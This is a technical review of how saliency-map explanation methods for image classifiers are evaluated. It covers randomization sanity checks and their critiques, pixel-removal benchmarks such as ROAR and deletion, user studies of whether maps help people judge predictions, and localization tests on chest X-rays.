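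They describe the problem as confounding. The task $T$ determines both what the trained model $M$ learns and which images $X$ the researcher tests it on, and the map $S$ depends on both. They therefore propose averaging the difference between the trained model's map and the random model's map over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Holding the image fixed already blocks the path they worry about in their causal graph, and Adebayo and colleagues used the same images for both networks. The formula makes more sense as a point about generality. A method's maps may hardly change for one task and change a lot for another, so failure on one task cannot show that its maps never depend on the weights.

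Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks for which a trained network should need something different from what an untrained one responds to:

- They erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell erased digits from whole ones. For a whole digit, its guided backpropagation map clearly differed from that of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99 percent accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted whichever object the network had to name.
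- They placed two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from one group of five classes, which included espresso, and never from the group that included baboon. After training to about 77 percent accuracy, the network's maps from both methods highlighted the espresso and not the baboon. A random network's maps covered both.

These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of what a network has learned. They are example maps without similarity scores, but the differences are visible.

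Yona and Greenfeld don't show that guided backpropagation can explain a particular class. In the espresso task a baboon is never the right answer, so training can teach the convolutional layers to suppress baboons for every class. This should affect guided backpropagation's maps, since Nie and colleagues found that training those layers removes background from the maps. A harder test would use two photographs, either of which could supply the label, and compute a map for each class from the same network. Yona and Greenfeld instead compared different networks. They conclude that a carefully run sanity check may be too weak a requirement to separate the existing methods.

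### What a random top leaves in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with two tests that gave conflicting results. In the first, they used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, blurred the 30 patches with the highest scores in each map, one after another, and measured how far the model's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In the second, they reset the network from the top down and compared maps by SSIM, and guided backpropagation did worse than those three methods.

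One reason, they argue, is that a top-down reset leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. Let $\phi$ be the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and $g$ the upper layers, which get random ones. The output is then $g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it. A faithful map must therefore leave the lake blank both before and after the reset, which makes the two maps more similar.

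Binder and colleagues illustrated this with VGG-16. They kept the layers up to the twelfth, reset the rest with five different sets of random weights, and made LRP maps. The maps still highlighted faces, hats, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick, and ignored the lake, skin and grass. The activations at layer 12 already showed much the same pattern.

Large activations in the lower layers also tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit just above the boundary receives $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, and each large one is at least $K$ times each small one. The unit multiplies them by random weights with mean zero. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's contribution exceeds it is at most

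$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this is about 3 percent. If there are 100 times as many small activations as large ones, it rises to 25 percent. So the parts of the image that excite the lower layers will usually dominate the output of random upper layers as well, and their outlines can persist in a map even when the method is not at fault. The theorem covers only a single unit, so for whole networks the argument relies on experiments like the one with VGG-16.

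The reset preserves the size of a contribution but not its sign. A random weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so a hat that supported a class before the reset may count against it afterwards, and a faithful signed map should show this change. Binder and colleagues accordingly say that the problem is especially severe when researchers compare absolute scores. Their argument could explain why an outline persists, but not why a whole map stays the same.

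Skip connections cause a related problem. In a residual network (ResNet), they carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, so part of the signal bypasses the random weights. When Binder and colleagues reset one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with their old values. The LRP map also barely changed. They split the map into two parts: the part from the skip connection was practically the same as before, while the weaker part from the reset layer had changed strongly. A completely different map would have misrepresented a network that still behaved much as before. This objection applies mainly to resetting one layer at a time.

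### Noise gets the best score

The other fault that Binder and colleagues found is in the comparison of the maps. At each position, SSIM multiplies a term for brightness by

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so this term is close to zero. In a test that rewards low similarity, that is nearly a perfect score.

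Even a little noise in an informative map improves a method's test result. Suppose a method's maps have variance 1, and the maps from before and after the reset have covariance 0.5. With $C = 0.01$, the term is 1.01/2.01, or 0.50. If we add independent noise with variance 1 to both maps, it falls to 1.01/4.01, or 0.25. The method now looks far more sensitive to the weights, although the noise contains no information about them.

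The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives the plain gradient an unfair advantage over smoother methods in these tests. Binder and colleagues conclude that the similarity score can serve as a yes-or-no test of whether the reset affected a map, but can't be used to rank the methods that pass. They call such testing "often overestimated" in the preprint and say more mildly in the version published in 2023 that it "can be overinterpreted".

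Blurring patches is also an imperfect standard, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, because it produces unnatural images and the result depends on how one alters the patches. Guided backpropagation's good result on that test does not show that it can explain a class. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and blurring it will usually lower the score of the predicted class, so a map that outlines that object can do well even if it would be the same for every other class.

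### Two repairs

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix these problems with two new versions of the parameter test that avoid the top-down order. They also object to scaling each map by its minimum and maximum, since these vary almost arbitrarily between methods, and repeat an earlier suggestion to divide by the root mean square of the scores instead.

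To reduce noise, their Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) averages the maps for 50 noisy copies of an image, once for the trained network and once for the reset one, and compares the two averages. It resets the layers from the bottom up. On ImageNet, SSIM rose strongly for gradient-based methods but barely changed for guided backpropagation. A higher SSIM means less sensitivity to the weights, so this confirms that noise had made the gradient look more sensitive than it was.

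However, noise did not cause most of the gap between methods. The largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Hedström and colleagues add that noise is arguably a property of the method, so removing it may give a misleading picture of the maps people will see. Averaging over noisy copies also turns the plain gradient into something close to SmoothGrad.

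Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. It resets every layer and measures how much more complex the map becomes. Complexity here is the entropy $\xi$ of a histogram of the map's scores, and the result is

$$q = \frac{\xi(\text{map after}) - \xi(\text{map before})}{\xi(\text{map before})}$$

If the scores are evenly divided between two bins before the reset and among four afterwards, the entropy doubles from $\log 2$ to $\log 4$, and $q = 1$. The idea is that a random network's output is less informative, so a faithful map of that output should be more disordered.

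This version ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. But a histogram doesn't record where values are in the map. If the bright region moved from a cat to a dog without changing its values, $q$ would be 0, as if the map had stayed the same. A high score is evidence that the distribution of values changed, not that the map tracks what the network uses. In some settings, LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below random maps, which contain no information about the model.

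Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the randomization tests by making slight or severe changes to images and models. They scored each test from 0 to 1 on whether its results stayed stable under slight changes and responded to severe ones. One of the two repairs scored highest in all 16 settings, although many of the differences were small. On one set of methods with VGG-16, the three tests scored 0.651, 0.650 and 0.649. No test scored above 0.74 in any setting.

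All the methods they examined, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree after the reset, so all passed the yes-or-no test. That is further evidence against "no change", but the test is very easy to pass.

### How recent papers use the test

Researchers developing new methods still run the parameter test, usually with changes that respond to these criticisms. *Playing the network backward* replaces SSIM with rank correlation and HOG, and cites Binder and colleagues. This avoids the high scores that SSIM gives to shared blank areas, but noise still has an advantage because unrelated noise also has a rank correlation near zero.

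The paper reports an unfavourable result for its own method. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the basic version's maps kept a rank correlation of 0.454 after a full reset, the highest of any method tested. The paper then compares the backward calculations themselves, treating each as a set of weighted routes from the output to the pixels. The routes changed sharply at the first reset layer, even though the maps kept much of their structure. So a calculation can depend on the weights even when most of that dependence isn't visible in the map. This may help someone repair the method, but a person looking at the map still can't see the difference, and the paper accepts that the maps fail.

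*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) shows how badly a single measure can mislead. It presents a small transformer for medical images that divides each image into 196 patches and produces its own map of the evidence for a class. Angelakis reset all the weights and compared 28 maps for each method. The overlap column gives the share of the top tenth of patches that stayed in the top tenth, and chance alone would give about 0.10.

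| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Overlap of top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Attention Rollout traces how a transformer combines its patches, and RISE hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output.

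The model's own map hardly changed after the reset when measured by cosine, but the overlap measure showed almost no trace of which patches had ranked highest. The cosine is high because the map is smooth and has no negative values. If two unrelated maps have the same average and their scores typically vary by a fraction $v$ of it, their expected cosine is roughly $1/(1+v^2)$, which is 0.96 for $v = 0.2$. Both maps consist mainly of the same flat background, which raises the cosine.

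The table doesn't support Angelakis's claim that Integrated Gradients is the most clearly sensitive method on all the measures. Its maps changed most by cosine, but their overlap of 0.225 is more than twice the chance level and the second highest of the five methods. Small differences mean little with only 28 maps per method, and the disagreement between the two measures is another reason not to rank methods by these scores.

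### What a pass and a fail license

A pass shows only that the reset affected the map, since noise passes too.

If a method produces an identical map after the network is fully reset, it can't be used to study what the network learned. If the map is only similar, one has to find out why. The method may have multiplied its scores by the photograph, the two maps may share blank areas, or trained lower layers may still be detecting the same features. Comparing signed scores, removing the multiplication and resetting every layer can separate these explanations. A method that fails on one task for a harmless reason may pass on another.

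Adebayo and colleagues describe methods that fail the tests as inadequate for tasks that depend on the model or the data, such as debugging or finding outliers. Later work suggests that this is too broad a claim for guided backpropagation. In Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, its maps revealed which object a network had learned to ignore, which could help with debugging. This fits Zheng and colleagues' view that such maps show the information a network takes in.

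The objections to the randomization tests don't justify using guided backpropagation to explain why a network chose one class over another. The evidence against that use doesn't depend on random weights, since Nie and colleagues also compared the maps of different classes within one trained network. Lower layers that don't respond to the lake won't respond to it for any class, so some similarity between the maps is legitimate. But the logits for "cat" and "dog" weight the remaining features differently, and a map that explains either one must reflect that difference. Guided backpropagation also did poorly in the Grad-CAM user study, which didn't use a similarity measure, so the choice of measure can't explain that result.

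## Do maps that look or localize better do better on other tests?

If crisp maps and high localization scores are signs of a good saliency method, the methods that have them should also do well on tests that measure neither appearance nor localization. Researchers have tried two kinds of test. In one, they remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and check how this affects the classifier. In the other, they give maps to people who have a task to do.

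### Removing pixels and retraining

Sundararajan and colleagues had objected that a classifier may fail on an altered photograph only because it never saw such images in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the damage alone matters. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the useful information was still in the photographs, but the original network couldn't use it because it hadn't been trained on such images.

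This is why their test, ROAR, retrains the network. Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels from every training and test image, then trained five new networks at each level and averaged their accuracy. They used ImageNet, the bird collection Birdsnap and the food collection Food-101, and compared the maps with a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which uses a network. Kim, Seo and colleagues later applied ROAR to RectGrad.

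The table gives the percentage of Birdsnap photographs classified correctly. With undamaged photographs, it was 66.65%. Lower numbers are better in the first two columns, and higher numbers are better in the last, which shows the reverse test, KAR. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them.

| Ranking of pixels | Top 10% removed | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
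|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.11 | 38.12 | 37.24 |
| Edge filter | 59.73 | 44.33 | 44.81 |
| Gradient | 62.12 | 56.08 | 57.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 64.79 | 60.30 | 62.64 |
| Guided backpropagation | 58.47 | 59.76 | 62.59 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.44 | 65.02 | 64.64 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 42.88 | 12.40 | 55.32 |
| VarGrad | 41.71 | 9.23 | 55.03 |

When 90 percent of the pixels were removed, the gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad all did worse than choosing pixels at random. Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which people had recommended for their cleaner pictures, did worse than the plain gradient. On ImageNet, the retrained network still reached 70.38 percent accuracy after the pixels that guided backpropagation ranked highest were removed, compared with 63.53 percent for random pixels. Hooker and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they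 write that these basic methods do worse than random at every level of removal, because guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets when only 10 percent of the pixels were removed.

Much of this poor performance comes from the signs of the scores. The rankings ran from the most positive score to the most negative, so removing the top 90 percent left the pixels with the most negative scores. For SmoothGrad, a network trained on those pixels reached 65.02 percent accuracy, and one trained on the top tenth reached 64.64 percent. Both ends of the ranking evidently hold useful pixels, as they would if only the size of a score mattered. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which removes their signs, the basic methods became slightly better than random. A gradient map drawn with absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues defined it, is therefore a weak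 guide to the useful pixels, though no worse than a random ranking.

Signs also help to separate SmoothGrad from its two relatives. If a pixel has the gradients $g_1, \dots, g_n$ on the noisy copies, with mean $\bar g$, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j g_j^2 = \bar g^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(g)$$

SmoothGrad keeps $\bar g$, SmoothGrad-Squared keeps the whole expression, and VarGrad keeps the variance. A pixel with gradients of 3, −3, 2 and −2 gets 0 from SmoothGrad and 6.5 from the other two. A pixel with a steady gradient of 1 gets 1 from SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, and 0 from VarGrad. Averaging signed gradients can erase the pixels to which the network is most sensitive and leave a smooth picture. This cancellation can't be the full explanation, since squaring without averaging brought only small gains, and Hooker and colleagues don't explain the rest.

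VarGrad does well on both localization and ROAR. In the August 2026 benchmark, its maps matched Grad-CAM's on ResNet-50 and were well ahead of the gradient's. But the two kinds of test may share a bias towards compact blobs. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. A network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't infer a whole missing object that way.

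*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports some direct evidence for such a bias from a ROAR test on CIFAR-10. When the researchers removed pixels in the order given by guided backpropagation or Integrated Gradients, accuracy held up until 70 percent were gone. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better than the researchers' own method. They suspected that smoothness was the reason, and when they smoothed their own maps, the difference largely disappeared.

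Like the patch-blurring test of Binder and colleagues, ROAR doesn't measure whether a map explains one class rather than another. The lowest Birdsnap accuracy, 5.20 percent, came from applying VarGrad to guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly depend on the class.

Retraining also has a drawback, because the network being tested is no longer the one the map explains. Suppose a model has to recover a signal $z$ from three inputs, $z + \eta$, $\eta$ and $\eta$, where $\eta$ is noise. It can subtract the average of the last two inputs from the first. Blanking the second input changes the output to $z + \eta/2$, so the model did depend on that input. But a retrained model would subtract only the third input and recover $z$ exactly, so ROAR would rate the second input as unimportant.

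Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR on artificial data in which four of 16 features carry the label and all 16 share a noise term. They call the other twelve uninformative, and treat the early loss of accuracy when these are removed without retraining as misleading. But a least-squares model will generally use those twelve to cancel the noise, so the loss partly reflects the original model's real dependence on them. ROAR is better evidence about which pixels are useful for a task than about which pixels a particular network used.

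### Deletion and insertion

Most papers skip the retraining, which takes a lot of computation. A deletion test blanks the highest-ranked pixels step by step and records the probability of the predicted class. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so a good map scores low on deletion and high on insertion.

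These tests keep the original network, but they don't separate the effect of losing evidence from the effect of unfamiliar damage to the image. The result also depends on what replaces the removed parts. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) note in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that these tests favour methods that use the same filler internally.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined how consistent such scores are. They used one small network, with 86 percent accuracy, and all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. For an image $x$ that becomes $x^{(k)}$ after $k$ pixels have gone, their main measure is the average loss of probability over $L$ steps:

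$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\Big)$$

They ran the test in two versions, one that removed the most relevant pixels first, where a large loss is good, and one that removed the least relevant first, where a small loss is good. (An insertion test with the same filler produces the second version's images in reverse order.) They compared the gradient, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition, the attribution method SHAP and an edge detector.

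The two removal orders gave nearly opposite rankings. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input or SHAP ranked highest, depending on whether the filler was the average colour or random colours. When the least relevant were removed first, gradient times input ranked last, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition ranked highest. An edge detector gives low scores to flat patches of colour, and painting over those has little effect on the classifier, so it can rank highest without using any information about the network. Negative scores were again a problem, because "least relevant first" then meant removing the most negative pixels, which may be quite influential.

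The methods' ranking also changed from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the methods rank identically on every image and 0 if the rankings agree no better than chance. Values under 0.65 usually count as unreliable, and the highest they found was 0.48. An average over thousands of images may still be stable, but it is little help in deciding whether to trust the map of a particular image.

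Tomsett and colleagues also found that, for SHAP, the loss of probability in one removal order had a correlation of 0.77 with the loss in the other. If the scores reflected only the quality of the map, images with a large loss in one order would tend to have a small loss in the other. The positive correlation suggests that the scores partly measure how easily an image loses probability, whichever pixels are removed. They say that their findings for one network may not apply to others, and present them as a demonstration that these scores can be unreliable.

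### Do the methods that localize best also score best on faithfulness?

Two recent papers report both kinds of score for the same methods, so the scores can be compared using their tables, although neither paper was designed to correlate them.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared six methods on six ImageNet networks. They included IDGI, a relative of Integrated Gradients that weights pixels by their squared gradients, and their own method, ERIG. On ResNet101 the scores of three of them were:

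| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap with object mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.021 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.514 | 0.129 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.162 |

IDGI ranks near the top on insertion and deletion but last on overlap. SmoothGrad ranks second on overlap and last on insertion, and ERIG does well on everything. The pattern is similar on the other networks. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between insertion and overlap ranges from −0.31 to 0.09, depending on the network, and the correlation between deletion and overlap ranges from −0.09 to 0.26. Six methods is a small sample, but these results show no sign of a strong relationship.

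Part of the conflict may come from how Myana and colleagues computed the overlap. They scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, cut it at 19 fixed thresholds and averaged the results. Squaring every value in such a map doesn't change the order of the pixels, so insertion and deletion scores stay the same. But it turns 0.5 into 0.25, so fewer pixels exceed each threshold and the overlap can drop sharply. Choe and colleagues had found the same problem with fixed thresholds. IDGI may therefore rank pixels on the object quite well and still get a very low overlap score.

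The result can also reverse between networks. In *Extremal Contours*, Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) tested five methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. With ResNet-50, the extremal perturbations method put 81 percent of its score on the annotated object and had the best faithfulness score of the five, 0.091. With a vision transformer, it put 76 percent on the object, the second-highest share, but had the worst faithfulness score, −0.052. All of these faithfulness scores are close to zero, so with 100 images I would not read much into the order. Neither result supports using localization as a stand-in for faithfulness.

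### Diseased leaves

The tests can disagree widely about two familiar methods, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. In *FedXCrop* (November 2026), Saini and Manikandan trained a small network, MobileNetV2, that identified 38 kinds of healthy and diseased leaves with 99.38 percent accuracy. They compared the two methods on 380 test images, 250 of which had usable masks of the diseased spots, or lesions.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
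|---|---|---|
| Highest pixel on a lesion | 32.0% | 61.6% |
| Share of total score on lesions | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Highest pixel on the leaf | 95.8% | 81.6% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.393 | 0.294 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.783 | 0.759 |
| Correlation with original map, final layer randomized | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Same, last feature block randomized too | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Same, whole network randomized | 0.18 | 0.26 |

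SmoothGrad does nearly twice as well in the pointing game on lesions, but an agronomist can't conclude from this that its maps show which symptoms the network recognised. The maps kept a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.81 with the originals after the top layers had lost everything they had learned, so a network that could no longer identify a disease would still produce much the same map. Lesions are spots of strong contrast, and a method that responds to contrast will find them regardless of what the network has learned.

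Both tests have limits. Saini and Manikandan had no expert annotations, so they marked as a lesion any part of a diseased leaf whose colour fell outside the healthy range. This marked some entire leaves and missed dark dead tissue. The randomization check used only 40 images, all of apple leaves. As Binder and colleagues argued, some similarity between maps is also legitimate while the lower layers keep their trained weights. SmoothGrad's correlation dropped to 0.32 once the next group of layers was randomized, so its maps depend on the network's feature detectors, though much less on the layers that classify the disease.

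### Helping people judge an answer

Saliency maps are meant for people, so a map could fail every test above and still be useful if it helped them make better decisions. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, recruited 320 members of the public and 11 machine learning researchers. Each participant saw a photograph with the label and confidence that ResNet-34 gave it, and decided whether the label was right. The network had classified a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly, and the remaining third had small alterations designed to fool it.

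One group saw only the label and confidence. Other groups also saw a Grad-CAM map, an extremal perturbations map, or the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label. The last group saw a map from PoolNet, which highlights the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. PoolNet is a real example of the object finder that gets a perfect localization score without explaining the classifier's decision.

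| What the participants saw | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| With Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| With extremal perturbations | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| With PoolNet | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| With similar photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Grad-CAM did no better than PoolNet, and neither did better than showing no map. The maps look more useful if one leaves out the doctored photographs and weights the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. Participants with heatmaps then reached up to 88.77 percent, versus 84.79 percent for those shown only the confidence. But PoolNet's maps also helped, so much of the benefit may come from directing people to the object rather than from showing anything about the network.

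Nguyen and colleagues also compared localization with people's accuracy, image by image. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, accuracy had a correlation of 0.21 with the pointing game and 0.22 with the overlap between map and box. For extremal perturbations on ImageNet, and for both methods on dogs, every correlation was between −0.12 and 0.07. Even the highest correlation, 0.22, means overlap accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in accuracy.

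The relationship is probably stronger than these numbers indicate. Only about two people judged each image with each kind of map, so the accuracy for a single image is very noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. The comparison also used only photographs that the network had classified correctly, so it can't show whether well-placed maps help people catch the network's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues had also already dropped the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study, because their maps looked too noisy to be useful.

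### Maps that make wrong answers convincing

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) examined how people judge a model's wrong predictions. Its 19 studies, with 50 participants each, covered Grad-CAM and three models with built-in explanations. In one task, participants saw a photograph and the map for the predicted class, but not the class name, and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they accepted 72.4 percent of the correct predictions and 67.2 percent of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 percent.

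So people believed most of the wrong answers. The study had no group without maps, however, and some people may agree with whatever a computer tells them. The small gap between how often people believed right and wrong answers is more informative, because it means the bird maps gave them very little help in telling the two apart. *HIVE* found almost no correlation between participants' confidence and how well the maps localized, whether measured by the pointing game, the energy pointing game or overlap with the box.

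In a harder task, participants could not simply answer yes. They saw four maps of the same photograph, one for each of four possible classes, and had to pick the map for the correct class. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, participants were right 71.2 percent of the time when the network had classified the bird correctly, but only 26.4 percent of the time when it had been wrong, which is when help would be most valuable.

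Telling participants the true class of the ImageNet photographs made them slightly worse at this task, though the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Kim, Meister and colleagues suggest that knowing the class may have led participants to prefer maps that highlight the object well, and that this is a poor guide to the right answer. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the framework for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, which tend to be unreliable. That criticism concerns a different kind of model and applies less to the four-way choice, which has a right answer.

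Participants still liked having explanations. They would switch to a model without explanations only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2 points for low-risk uses such as naming birds, 8.2 for medium-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones.

### Predicting the classifier and finding its faults

A person who understands a classifier should be able to predict what it will do, including when it will be wrong. Colin and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people do this, using 1,150 online participants. In each of three sessions, a participant studied five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. The participant then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without any maps. Showing maps at this stage could have given away the answers without teaching the participant anything. A method's usefulness is its group's accuracy divided by the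 accuracy of the group that never saw a map, so 1 means no benefit.

| Maps studied | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

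The husky network had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. In the last session, participants with Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84.1 percent of the time, against 62.9 percent for those without maps. This is good evidence that a saliency map can expose a misleading cue. Such a map would count as a miss in the pointing game, as would a map that highlights the tags on the horse photographs.

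For the leaves, which are distinguished by their veins and edges, the noisy plain gradient tied for first place. None of the maps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows people where to look but not what to look for. Someone who learns that the network used a fox's ears still doesn't know which ear shape indicates which species. They found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

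They also compared usefulness with deletion scores, a common measure of faithfulness. The methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful for huskies and leaves. Deletion scores are unreliable, so this doesn't show that faithful maps are unhelpful to people, but it does mean that neither deletion scores nor box-based scores can replace a test with users.

The husky study made the fault fairly easy to find, since the network got half of the examples wrong. People looking for bugs may not use the maps at all. Nguyen and colleagues report that Adebayo's group found that people given maps to debug models relied heavily on the predicted labels instead. (They cite the 2018 sanity checks, but that paper had no participants, and the finding fits the later *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*.) If a network calls a husky a wolf, the label alone shows that something is wrong,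 so a study has to separate that clue from whatever the map adds.

*On Thin Ice* (Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues, 2025) applies saliency methods to a program that finds harbour seals in drone photographs. The program sometimes mistook black ice for a seal, and the saliency maps highlighted the ice. But the program had already drawn a box around the ice, so anyone checking its output would have found the error without a map. For the real seals, one method's highest-scoring pixel fell inside 125 of 132 boxes, and another's fell inside only 92. Masking the seals made the detections disappear in 97 percent of cases, which is strong evidence that the program relied on the animals. It doesn't show which method described that reliance better, because the masking result doesn't depend on the maps.

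## How far can localization vouch for saliency maps in medical imaging?

In medical imaging, the annotated region is often a radiologist's outline of diseased tissue. This outline seems a much better standard for judging a saliency map than a box around a cow, because a model can reasonably use a meadow as a clue to a cow but should base a diagnosis on the disease. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, a heatmap could help physicians see whether a model relies on the areas they would examine themselves or on irrelevant spots.

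Experts take a long time to outline findings on medical images, so developers usually train a classifier on labels for whole images and add saliency maps afterwards to show where the finding is. They often judge the maps by eye. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* reports that its model is easier to explain than a ResNet that processes a whole scan. As part of the evidence, a radiologist rated 150 of the ResNet's Grad-CAM maps and found that 37 highlighted the right slice of the scan and none pointed to the core of the lesion. These maps are a poor guide to where lesions are, but we can't tell from the ratings whether they misrepresent which parts of the scan the ResNet used.

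Clinicians' approval is no more reliable as a guide. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) cite one study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly, and another in which saliency maps improved clinicians' readings no more than the model's prediction alone did.

### Clues outside the outline

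A lesion outline records where the disease is, but a classifier can predict the disease from other cues. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists scanner type, text markers, chest drains and surgical skin markings among the cues that diagnostic models have used. Doctors insert chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a classifier that detects drains can do well on patients who are already being treated and miss those who still need a diagnosis.

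A drain has a location that a saliency map could highlight, but a scanner may affect the contrast or noise of the entire image. *An unexpected confounder* found that classifiers given brain scans from different databases used the shape of the brain, even where it had no clinical relevance. Aligning the brains' contours beforehand removed the effect.

The choice of image can also reveal the diagnosis. In *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* (2022), Wallis and Buvat classified tumours with high accuracy without using any information about the tumours. They attribute this to how radiologists selected a few slices from each patient's scan. To show a pituitary tumour, for example, a radiologist will choose a slice through the base of the brain, so the surrounding anatomy is a clue to the diagnosis.

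Some evidence outside the outline reflects real facts about the patient rather than errors in the data. Arun and colleagues mention that low lung volumes and a portable X-ray machine suggest a patient in hospital, who may be more likely to have pneumonia. If a classifier used these clues, a faithful map of it would score badly against a box around the infection.

### Eight methods on chest X-rays

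Arun and colleagues ran four tests on eight saliency methods. They used two collections of chest X-rays, one of 10,675 images with any collapsed lung outlined and one of 14,863 images with boxes around any pneumonia. For each collection, they trained Inception v3 to detect the condition.

The first test measured localization. A threshold on a saliency map selects some of its pixels. Precision is the share of the selected pixels that lie inside the annotation, and recall is the share of the annotation that they cover. Arun and colleagues plotted precision against recall for all thresholds and took the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect. For comparison, they scored the average of all the annotations in the training and validation images. This average, like the centre baseline, does not depend on the image being tested or on a classifier. They also scored networks trained directly on the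 annotations.

| | Collapsed lung, outlines | Pneumonia, boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (Integrated Gradients with smoothing) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average annotation | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on the annotations | 0.404 | 0.596 |

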